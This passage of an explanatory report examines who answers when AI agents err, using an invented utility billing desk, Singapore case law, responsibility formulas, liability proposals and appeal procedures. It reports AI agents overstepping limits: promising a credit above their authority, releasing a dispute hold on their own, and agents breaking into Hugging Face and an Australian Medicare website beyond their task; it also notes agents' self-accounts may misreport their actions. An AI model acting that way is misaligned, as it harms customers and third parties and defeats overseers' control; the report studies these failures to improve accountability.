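Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake that B2C2 should not profit from. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone acting by mistake would accept it, and meaning to take advantage. They found that he had set it mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also held that the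 customers' mistake concerned how the exchange would work, not the terms of the trades, and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have let the cancellation stand because he thought any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority relied on the fact that the programs were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. With such a program, it makes sense to ask why a programmer chose a price of 10 bitcoin. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and if it promises a strange refund, no programmer chose the amount. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this gap in Singapore's law on mistakes. The billing desk's problem is easier in one way, because a person reads the letter and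 a court can ask what she knew.

UNCITRAL's model law offers countries an optional rule for such cases. The customer can't rely on an automated action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. The first condition may be harder for the company to meet. If its tests show that its agent invents a refund amount in one letter out of 500, it can hardly claim that it could not have expected this.

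### A $350 promise from an agent with a $200 limit

Suppose a customer's bill is $120 too high because someone misread his meter. The decision agent mistakenly approves a credit of $350, above its $200 limit. The payment system refuses the credit, but the messaging agent has already written to him, "We have approved a credit of $350, which will appear on your next bill." He leaves less money in his bank account than usual, so when the next bill arrives without the credit, the automatic payment fails and his bank charges him $30.

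The agent had no permission to make this promise and had arranged nothing to fulfill it, although a manager with a higher limit could still keep it. Under the approach in the texts above, the letter is the company's own statement, and what the recipient can claim depends on how a court treats it.

| If the letter counts as | The customer gets |
|---|---|
| Nothing more than a mistake | $120, which the company owed him anyway |
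| A careless misstatement that he relied on | $120 + $30 = $150 |
| A binding promise | $350, and perhaps the $30 as well |

In common-law countries, such as the United States and Britain, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return. A letter that only announces a credit may not bind the company, because the customer may have given nothing for it. If the company had offered $350 to settle the dispute and the customer had accepted, he would have given up his complaint in return, and the promise would probably bind. US courts can also enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, though they may award only what that person lost by relying on it.

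The size of the bill matters too. A $350 credit looks plausible on a $900 bill, but a customer offered that credit on a $150 bill should have suspected a mistake.

The company could also make the promise binding afterwards by ratifying it. If the desk manager reads the file and writes, "Sorry for the delay, your $350 is on its way," she has probably done so. The outcome is less clear if a handler approves the case unread, along with hundreds of others. Ratification normally requires knowing the important facts, but a court might find that a company that approves letters without reading them has accepted the risk.

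There is a good case for making the company pay the full $350. The company set the limit and could have checked the letter against it before sending, while the customer had no way to see it. If hidden limits could cancel promises, a company could let its agents calm angry customers with generous letters and then pay only the ones who persist. The customer would also be worse off than if a clerk at the refund counter had made the same promise, only because the company replaced the clerk with software.

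One argument against making the promise binding is that he was never owed the $230, and other customers may end up paying for it through their bills. A clerk can make only so many mistakes in a day, but an agent with a faulty instruction could send the same letter to 400 people within an hour, at a cost of $92,000. People would also have a reason to trick agents into generous promises. And if every mistaken promise were binding, companies might tell their agents to promise nothing, which would bring back the needless refusals that Tang and colleagues measured.

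A regulated utility may have a further defense. Many US utilities must charge the rates they have filed with a regulator, and courts have refused to enforce lower rates that companies privately promised. In *Maislin Industries v. Primary Steel* (1990), the Supreme Court sided with a bankrupt trucking company that claimed its full filed rates from a customer after agreeing to lower ones. A single credit for an error might fall outside that rule, but the utility would need legal advice before promising to honor all such letters.

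The objections are convincing if the customer noticed the mistake or caused it, or if the company corrected it before he acted on it. They are much weaker when he relied on a single plausible letter. If the desk sends two such letters a month, honoring them costs about $5,520 a year, which is a fair price for the company's failure to check its limit. If a faulty instruction causes the desk to send 400, it seems reasonable to let the company withdraw the promises within a day or two, as long as it corrects each bill and covers whatever people lost in the meantime.

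All of this assumes that the customer can prove what the agent promised. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Someone who received the same promise by phone, or in a chat window that has since closed, would depend on the company's records. The company should therefore send customers a written copy of anything its agents promise them.

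## Who answers when work passes through many hands

A court can treat an AI agent's letter as the company's own statement without asking who inside the company caused a mistake in it. The company still has to find out, because someone must correct the fault before it harms another customer. If several people, agents and vendors each contributed a little, each may have a fair reason to blame someone else.

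### How responsibility goes missing

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. One official supplies a figure, another drafts a paragraph, a minister signs the policy, and each can say that the policy would have gone ahead without them. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person did and knew, instead of blaming only the minister or the government as a whole.

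When many people contribute to an outcome, a patient investigator can often work out who did what. In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a harder problem. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible because she can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its programmer nor its operator could predict, and Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unfair.

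In practice, people often blame someone anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if they had little control over it, and so protect the technology and its maker. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. US safety investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

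Sometimes nobody is held accountable. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", in which an organization delegates a decision to a rule or a system. The employee a customer complains to can't change the decision, and the people who wrote the rule never hear the complaint. A clerk who says "the computer won't let me" is probably working within an accountability sink.

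### Assigning the duty beforehand

One reply is that such gaps appear only when people fail to decide in advance who will answer. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for a learning machine depends on the rules and practices around it, not on the technology alone. The law has long assigned responsibility for dog bites in advance. An owner can't predict every bite, but in many places she must pay for one even if she was careful, and she can know this before she gets the dog.

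This is convincing for accountability and liability. The utility company can decide today who must explain a wrongful disconnection and who will pay for it, without knowing how it will happen. It is less convincing for moral blame, which was part of Matthias's concern, because a manager's name on a form doesn't make it fair to blame her for something she couldn't have prevented. Assigning duties can even create a crumple zone, if the company makes a junior employee answerable without giving them the power to change anything.

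### One wrong disconnection

In the invented billing desk example, suppose the customer with the doubled bill withholds the disputed amount and complains again. A second complaint must go to a handler, and the company puts the disputed amount on hold until the handler decides. Overnight, the orchestrator finds the decision agent's earlier refusal on file, marks the dispute closed and releases the hold.

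A collections agent, which the company rents from a software vendor, then adds her account to Friday's list of 200 customers to disconnect. Company policy requires a handler to confirm that none of them has an open dispute. A newly hired handler has one hour for the list, or 18 seconds per account. The list shows no dispute for her, so he approves it, and a remote switch in her meter cuts off the power. She loses $240 worth of food and medicine and spends $160 on a hotel.

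Afterwards, the handler can say the list showed no dispute, the collections department can say it found no hold, and the billing desk can say a person approved the disconnection. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the same pattern in software teams, where the reviewer points to the automated checks and the checks rely on an agent's own report.

### Measuring how much each failure mattered

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a formula for how much one party's conduct mattered to an outcome. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this party's conduct made the difference. Then

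degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Conduct that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

The wrong disconnection required both the released hold and the handler's approval. If either had been missing, the power would have stayed on. Each failure made the difference without any other change, so k = 0 for both and each scores 1.

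Now suppose that the vendor had also set the collections agent to ignore holds. Either the released hold or this faulty setting would have been enough to put the customer on the list:

disconnected = (hold released **or** holds ignored) **and** list approved

If the setting had been correct, the outcome would have depended on whether the hold was released. Correcting the setting is one change, so k = 1 and the released hold scores 1/2. The faulty setting also scores 1/2, while the handler's approval still scores 1.

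These scores measure causation, and using them to divide the customer's $400 loss would be a mistake. They don't add up to 1, and the scores of the six voters in the close election total 6. Rescaling them doesn't help, because the customer also scores 1, as nobody would have disconnected her if she had paid the disputed amount. In the version without the faulty setting, dividing the loss equally among the three scores of 1 would leave her with $133, although she did nothing wrong. The vendor's mistake also halves the score for the released hold, although the company was no more careful than before.

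*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal. This definition might exclude the customer as a cause, since people normally withhold money they dispute. But a court that divides damages also asks who had a duty and failed to meet it. It might find the utility 70% at fault for releasing the hold and the vendor 30% at fault for the setting, and order them to pay $280 and $120 respectively.

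The formula is more useful for finding weak points. On an ordinary Friday, the hold and a careful handler both protect a customer with an open dispute. Each scores 1/2 for keeping her power on, because if one failed, the other would still protect her. If the handler has only 18 seconds and approves everything, the hold scores 1, which means the customer depends on it alone. Chockler and Halpern recommend using the scores to check fault tolerance in this way.

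They also define a degree of blame, which averages a party's responsibility over the situations that the party considered possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. A court may prefer to judge blame by what someone should have known. By that standard, a doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented danger has a great deal of blame, though he has none based on what he knew.

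Suppose everyone at the desk knows that one in 200 listed accounts has a dispute that the list doesn't show. The new handler's blame for approving one account unread is then only 1/200. The desk manager allows one hour per list, and that decision affects four lists a month, or 800 accounts. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful disconnection in a month is 1 − 0.995⁸⁰⁰, or about 98%. The manager's blame for that result is also about 98% if the handler would have caught every error with enough time.

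The formula doesn't separate the person with control from the person in the crumple zone, because the handler's 800 approvals taken together have the same 98% chance of including an error. The two differ because she could have changed the schedule and the handler couldn't. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what else a person could have done, so the formula can't determine who deserves the blame.

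### Testing the candidates

Proposals differ on who should answer for the disconnection. The table shows whether each party had authority over it, knew about the dispute, could have prevented the disconnection and could pay for the harm.

| Who would answer | Authority | Knowledge | Power to prevent it | Means to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handler who approved the list | Yes, formally | No, the list showed no dispute | Little, in 18 seconds | No |
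| A named owner of the workflow | Yes, if the role covers disconnections | Could get it from the trace | Yes, by changing or stopping the workflow | Only with the company's money |
| An owner of each weekly list | Yes, over all 200 accounts | Of the error rate, but not of this case | Yes, by holding back the list | Only with the company's money |
| The utility, as deployer | Yes | Yes, but split between departments | Yes | Yes |
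| The model's developer or the agent's vendor | No | No | Only if its product was at fault | Usually |
| An insurer or shared fund | No | No | Only indirectly, through its conditions | Yes |
| The agents themselves | Only what people grant them | Yes, if they share records | By raising an alarm in time | No |

Only the utility does well on all four tests, but it needs a person to explain anything to the customer or change Friday's schedule.

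### Naming the person who answers

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes that small and medium-sized companies give each workflow a named human owner and each agent a one-page charter similar to the role record. The proposal is sensible, but it comes from a position paper with no field study behind it.

The disconnection shows a weakness in naming a separate owner for each workflow. The desk manager owns billing disputes, and someone in another department presumably owns collections. The fault became harmful when the case passed between them, and each can say that the other should have caught it. The company could avoid this by naming one owner for every disconnection, with the power to stop agents in both departments.

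Romanchuk and Bondar offer three choices to organizations whose agents make decisions faster than people can review them. An organization can slow the agents down until people can keep up. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions, or for the system, and accept some errors in individual cases. Or it can let the system decide and treat any harm as the organization's liability, which in their view gives up on individual responsibility.

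The best choice depends on how much harm an error would do. For small credits, the owner of a batch can check a sample and accept that a few customers will get the wrong amount. For disconnections, a random sample of 20 accounts from a list of 200 would have only a 10% chance of including the one wrong case, and a low error rate doesn't help a household that has lost power by mistake. Reviewing all 200 at six minutes each would take 20 of the 90 hours that the three handlers have each week. If software first picked out the customers who had complained in the past 60 days and found 15, reviewing them would take an hour and a half.

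UK banks have had named owners since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas he or she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system run by a company in the same group, and many customers couldn't get to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the supplier was ready. The bank paid most of the money, but Abarca, who hadn't written the faulty software, still had to answer for how he had supervised its supplier. No AI agents were involved, but this division of responsibility would also suit work done by them.

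### Signing for work that an agent did

Some organizations require a named person to sign for AI-made work. Since 2004, contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have added a "Signed-off-by" line to their changes, mainly to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The project forbids AI agents to add this line. A person must review all the generated code, sign it and take full responsibility for it, while a separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool. Fedora, another Linux project, adopted a similar policy in 2025.

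These policies are recent, and evidence that they reduce faults is hard to find. Older experience suggests that names help people trace problems more than prevent them. In 2021, kernel developers learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed changes as an experiment. The developers used their records to re-examine 435 contributions from the university and found 39 that needed fixing. But the researchers had sent the deliberately flawed changes under false names, so signatures are reliable only if someone checks who is signing.

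Lawyers are a closer comparison because they have to sign what they file in court. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The fine was widely reported, yet by the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide about similar inventions, many involving people without a lawyer. The duty to sign clearly doesn't make everyone read what they file, though nobody knows how many errors there would have been without it.

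A signature would change very little for the new handler. The company already has his approval on file, and adding his name to each of 200 disconnections would make him easier to blame without giving him more time. A sign-off policy seems fair only if the person signing can refuse and has time to look for reasons to refuse.

### Making the deployer pay

The most detailed official discussion of who should pay when an agent causes harm is *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital industries. The paper reports the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. Most thought courts could handle many cases under existing law, especially contract and negligence. The paper makes no specific recommendations.

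The disconnected customer has a contract with the utility, so she may not need to prove that anyone was careless. A lodger in her house has no such contract. If his medicine spoiled, he would normally have to prove negligence by showing that the utility owed him a duty of care, fell short of it and caused his loss, and that it could have foreseen that kind of loss.

The company might reply that nobody could have foreseen an orchestrator releasing a hold on its own. This generally wouldn't help, because liability depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Anyone can foresee that medicine will spoil without a refrigerator. Some members of IMDA's group went further and argued that companies know agents behave unpredictably, so they accept that risk by using them. Others worried that existing law might make no one pay for a type of harm that nobody expected.

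Proof is a bigger obstacle for the lodger. He would need traces from two departments and perhaps the vendor's code, for a claim worth a few hundred dollars. IMDA suggests further study of simpler procedures and of legal presumptions, which would let a court assume some facts unless the company disproves them. A presumption makes sense here because the company chose what its systems would record.

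Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar result from a different principle, that no agent, human or artificial, can make promises on behalf of another. In his account, a model's output is therefore a suggestion, and whoever receives it chooses whether to act on it. Responsibility passes with that choice to the agent's owner and finally to the person who uses the service.

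This explains why the utility shouldn't simply blame the model. But a receiver can refuse a bad suggestion only if it can recognize one, and a developer may know about a weakness that its customers can't see. The principle also fits people who choose to use an agent much better than people affected by one, such as the lodger, who had no choice. Burgess accepts that the agent must fix any problems involving third parties, but in practice someone with money has to do it.

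Public rules mostly require deployers to organize supervision, and they leave compensation to other law. Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and one of its four parts is about making humans meaningfully accountable. According to Latham & Watkins, it also recommends that organizations tell users what an agent can do, what data it can reach and whom to contact about problems. The framework is guidance and doesn't settle who pays. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's errors, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. She added that consumer protection laws still apply and that companies must assign roles internally.

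The EU AI Act goes further, because its duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems is binding. That duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the duty will now begin on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even if the Act covered the billing desk, it would not by itself give the customer her $400.

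### Contracts that send the loss back to the deployer

If the vendor's faulty setting was partly to blame, the utility could pay the customer and then ask the vendor for a share, unless their contract rules this out. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

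Such a clause binds the utility but not the disconnected customer, who never agreed to it. She can still claim from the utility, and the clause affects only whether the utility can recover the money. Such clauses are more of a problem when the user is an individual who clicked "I agree". Members of IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with the whole loss. Some countries, including Singapore, limit such disclaimers by law.

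A large utility may be able to negotiate a contract in which the vendor accepts liability for faulty settings and for updates the utility didn't approve, while the utility stays responsible for its own rules and permissions. A small company usually has to accept the standard terms, so it should at least know before the first accident that nobody will share the cost.

### Making the developer pay

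Developers can make a model more reliable for everyone, but they don't know how each customer will use it. The case for developer liability is therefore strongest when the model does something that no reasonable deployer would expect. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives the example of an assistant that has to book a class at midnight. The server with its user's data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it without being told to and leaks other people's information.

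The July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, prompted US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy to announce the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. The act is aimed at this kind of behavior. The main federal law on hacking generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing.

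MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply that law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

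The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it in November 2026, and its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill would also do nothing for the disconnected customer, because nobody hacked anything and the collections agent had permission to use the switch.

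Product liability might help her more, because a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. Another bill from Hawley, with Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products for this purpose, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. In the EU, a revised product liability directive applies to AI systems that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses. If the vendor's setting was a defect, the customer might recover the cost of her spoiled food and medicine but probably not the hotel bill. If the only fault was the utility's orchestrator releasing the hold, the vendor would owe her nothing.

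### Paying first and dividing the cost later

The customer shouldn't have to wait while companies argue about defects. One form of strict liability that IMDA considers has one party compensate the victim first, without proof of fault, and then recover money from others who were at fault. For the disconnection, the utility is the obvious party to pay first. The customer knows who it is, and it controlled the switch and has far better access to the evidence than she does.

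The second Business Times article, by a senior official at Singapore's government technology agency, objects that strict liability creates moral hazard because a company that must pay regardless of fault has no reason to test its agents. But a company that tests carefully causes fewer accidents and so pays less. At $400 per household, a utility that wrongly disconnects two households a year would pay $800, while one that disconnects 20 would pay $8,000. The objection fits the vendor better if its contract makes the utility solely responsible, since the vendor then pays nothing for wrongful disconnections and gains less from careful testing.

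Insurance could pay if a deployer can't. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington of compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States. Under that law, each operator buys private insurance up to a fixed amount. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a limit.

The experts on the panel thought AI risks would be hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and many companies' systems may share the same weakness. Insurers can usually cover house fires because few of their customers have one on the same day. If 50 utilities rent the same AI collections agent, one bad update could cause wrongful disconnections at all 50 at once. A shared fund could still pay the victims, but if every utility contributes the same amount, the careful ones will subsidize the careless ones. It would be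 fairer for each utility's contribution to rise with its number of wrongful disconnections, provided somebody checks that number.

### Agents that give accounts of their own work

Some computer scientists want agents to take part in accountability themselves. In *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio write an accountability as A(x, y, r, u), meaning that once the condition r holds, y may ask x for an account of whether u has happened, and x must give one. For example, x could be the orchestrator, y the handler, r the customer's appearance on the disconnection list, and u a person's decision on her dispute. Once the customer was on the list, the handler could ask about the decision, and the orchestrator would have to show the recorded decision or report that there isn't one.

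This duty to explain is separate from the duty to succeed. Under an ordinary commitment, the other side can complain when a promise fails but isn't entitled to an explanation. Baldoni and colleagues therefore add a second statement, R(x, q), in which agent x accepts that it is in a position to bring about q. A designer can then check whether each accountability has a matching responsibility. If the handler may ask whether a person decided the dispute, but no agent or employee has accepted responsibility for getting that decision, the designer can find the gap before any customer loses power.

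Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want agents to go through the whole process of accountability. An agent would have to anticipate what others might ask and keep the records it needs to answer. The paper also distinguishes four remedies that may follow: correcting the error, compensating the victim, punishing those responsible and preventing a recurrence. An agent could help correct the error by restoring the hold, and could perhaps help prevent a recurrence by accepting a new rule. But compensation requires someone with money, and punishment requires someone with something to lose, which, as Liu pointed out, an agent does not have.

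Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to work harder at tasks for which it could face sanctions. That may be true of software that calculates what it stands to gain or lose, but there is less reason to expect it of agents built on language models. Both papers propose ideas without testing them in a working organization. Since a model's explanation may not match what it did, recorded facts are safer to rely on than accounts it writes afterwards.

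The most practical idea for the utility is that some events should trigger an account automatically. Releasing a hold with no handler's decision on record could be one such event. The orchestrator's report would then reach the owner of disconnections on Friday morning, while the customer still had power.

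## How affected people can challenge what agents did

An automatic alarm catches a mistake only if somebody foresaw the event that should set it off. Otherwise, the company may depend on the customer to report the mistake, and her complaint has to reach someone who can put things right.

In the invented billing desk example, suppose the decision agent rejects the complaint from the customer with the doubled bill, and she refuses to pay the $140 she disputes. This time she keeps her electricity, but a collections agent adds a $15 late fee and passes the debt to an outside collector. The collector adds a $35 fee and reports the debt to a credit bureau, a company that records how reliably people pay.

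To get an AI agent's action undone, an affected customer has to learn what the agents did, identify the action she objects to and get reasons she can use. Her complaint then needs a reviewer who doesn't rely on the agent and can change the result. Finally, the company has to repair the later effects and change the system, or the next customer will have the same trouble.

### Finding out what happened

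The utility notifies her of the refusal by letter, but she might not learn of the transfer until the collector calls. Late notice was a problem long before AI agents. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse residents of fraud. The agency sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and the software treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds.

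The utility should therefore write to her with a reference number for the refusal before it passes on the debt. The number is especially useful when several companies are involved. An opinion article in Observer imagines a patient who gets the wrong medicine after the agents of several companies have handled the prescription. Each company has a log that clears it of blame, none has a record of what passed between the companies, and the patient blames whichever one she can see. If the utility sends the reference number with the debt, the collector can trace the customer's objection to the refusal.

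Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving different people different views of the same event, all tied to one identifier. An engineer may need the full trace, while the customer needs to know what the agent did to her account, on what basis, which organization is responsible and how to object. The records also have to last until she discovers the problem. If the utility deletes traces after 90 days and she learns of the debt in the fifth month, when a phone company checks her credit, the reviewer will have little to examine.

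### Reasons that a customer can use

A customer can't do anything with a letter that says "Your charges match your meter readings," even though the statement is true. Suppose the letter instead listed the facts behind the decision: "We charged you for meter A from March 1 to March 31 and for meter B from March 9 to March 31." The agent had the same dates and found nothing wrong with them, but the customer knows she has only one meter and would probably notice the overlap at once. A good statement of reasons can therefore let customers supply knowledge that the company's system lacks.

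In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her only a complex formula would not be adequate, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

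The billing desk should fill in such reasons from recorded facts, not from the agent's own account of its decision.

### A reviewer with other evidence and the power to act

The cheapest reviewer would be another copy of the decision agent. It might catch a slip, such as a misread digit, but would probably miss the double charge for the same reason the first copy did. When Shi and DiFranzo looked for independent checks in agent systems, they counted a second call to the same model only if there was evidence that the checker was separate from the agent or used different information.

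A human reviewer can fail this test too if she reads only the agent's summary. She should start with the customer's own words and look at the original records, including the technician's note of when the new meter was installed.

The company could still let the second copy grant appeals, up to a spending limit, but require a person to make any decision that upholds a refusal. Customers with an obvious case would then get their money within minutes, and nobody would lose an appeal to the same model that rejected their complaint.

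The reviewer also needs the power to cancel the charge and to stop collection while she looks into it. If she can only recommend a correction, the collections agent may keep working from the old balance until someone else acts on her recommendation.

### Repairing what the mistake set off

Cancelling the $140 doesn't repair everything. Suppose the phone company has also demanded a $200 deposit because of the entry on her credit record. The original error has led to demands for $390, and several organizations have to reverse what they did.

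| Later effect | Who has to act | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| The $15 late fee | The utility | Cancel it along with the $140 |
| The collector's calls and $35 fee | The utility, then the collector | Recall the debt, cancel the fee and confirm that the calls have stopped |
| The entry on her credit record | The collector and the credit bureau | Delete it and tell companies that recently received it |
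| The $200 deposit | The phone company | Check her record again and return the money |

In their audit, Shi and DiFranzo didn't count an agent's retries as recovery, because trying a task again doesn't undo its outside effects and can make them worse. They recommend that deployers work out in advance which effects they can reverse, pause or compensate for. Effects that are hard to repair should have a stronger check beforehand. The utility could make the collections agent wait 30 days after a refusal before it passes on a disputed debt. This would give the customer time to appeal while the mistake still affects only one company.

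Under US law, if she disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of the collector's notice, the collector must stop collecting until it has verified the debt. But it may verify the debt by asking the utility, which will confirm the same wrong amount from its system. The utility has to correct the amount first, then the correction has to reach everyone who received the debt, and each of them has to confirm the change.

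### Changing the system as well as the bill

If the reviewer corrects only this customer's bill, the next person with a replaced meter will have to go through the same procedure. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm can follow when successful appeals fix only individual cases. From 2015, the government used software to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment from people who appeared to have received too much. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge his rulings, but it kept using averaging until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

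Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI agents, but agents could produce the same result if successful appeals never reach the person who sets the rules. At the billing desk, a reversal should go to the accountable owner, who can add a rule about replaced meters. The owner should also have someone find every meter the company replaced in the past year and correct the affected bills, including those of customers who never complained.

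In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways of appealing a social network's decision to suspend an account. Participants saw the decision as no fairer with any of them than with no appeal. Many objected to the use of automation or to the site's rules, which someone reviewing a single case can't change. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether appeals correct mistakes, but it suggests that an appeal form alone won't win much trust.

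The 2022 framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues includes explanations and requests for human review, but it also covers wider kinds of challenge. Outsiders would have tools to examine the system as a whole, and people would have a way to influence its design before anyone uses it.

### What builders publish about challenges

The full results of the audit by Shi and DiFranzo show how many of their 63 public documents describe each safeguard.

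| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How agents act through tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Traces of what agents did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints before important actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A validator independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a harmful action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

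Three rows add up to 62 because the question didn't apply to one document. The "partly" column shows that builders often mention review or feedback, but many don't explain who reviews complaints or what can result from them. None of the documents about agents in operation had a clear way to challenge an action. The only document that had one was the framework by Alfrink's group, which is general design advice.

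The audit covers a hand-picked sample and looks only at what builders publish, not what they do. One person did most of the coding, and nobody independently checked it. There is also little reason to discuss complaints in a paper about a new technique, though the 17 documents that weren't research papers showed the same pattern. What companies publish still matters, because customers need to find a procedure before they can use it.

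### People who never dealt with the agent

The billing customer at least has an account and a letter. Many people affected by an agent never asked for its help and aren't customers of the company that runs it, so they may have neither. Thirty of the 63 documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but Shi and DiFranzo found that they rarely included any way to notify those people or let them object.

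Even a national government can be in this position. In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

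| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the website |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency uses for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the website has a security weakness |

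The agency heard nothing for 83 days, then almost missed the email telling it of the breach. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that email. OpenAI attributed its delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The harm seems to have been limited. The website held no individual patient data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The case concerns a break-in rather than a decision that someone could appeal, but it shows how much the ability to challenge an agent's actions depends on being told about them. Australia had cybersecurity staff and the legal right to object, but it didn't detect the breach and learned of it only when the company told it. A private person whose data an agent had copied would have had even less chance of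 finding out.

No law aimed at AI agents required OpenAI to report the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they choose whether to notify anyone, and that they would welcome a legal duty. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider deadlines for such reports. The review creates no duty and sets no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

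Notice also has to reach someone who will read it. A company that runs agents on other people's websites should look for a named security contact, follow up if nobody replies within a day, and have a public address where outsiders can report what its agents have done.

### Employees whom agents manage

Agents can also affect the people who work beside them. Suppose the utility uses an agent to rate its case handlers, and the agent gives the experienced handler a poor score because she takes longer on bills that look odd. Her manager then cuts her bonus. The handler may not know that an agent produced the score, or that the score was based on how long she took and left out the errors she caught.

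The handler needs much the same things as the customer, but complaining is harder for her because her income depends on the manager who accepted the score. Someone outside her line of management should therefore review the score, and the company should not penalize her for challenging it.

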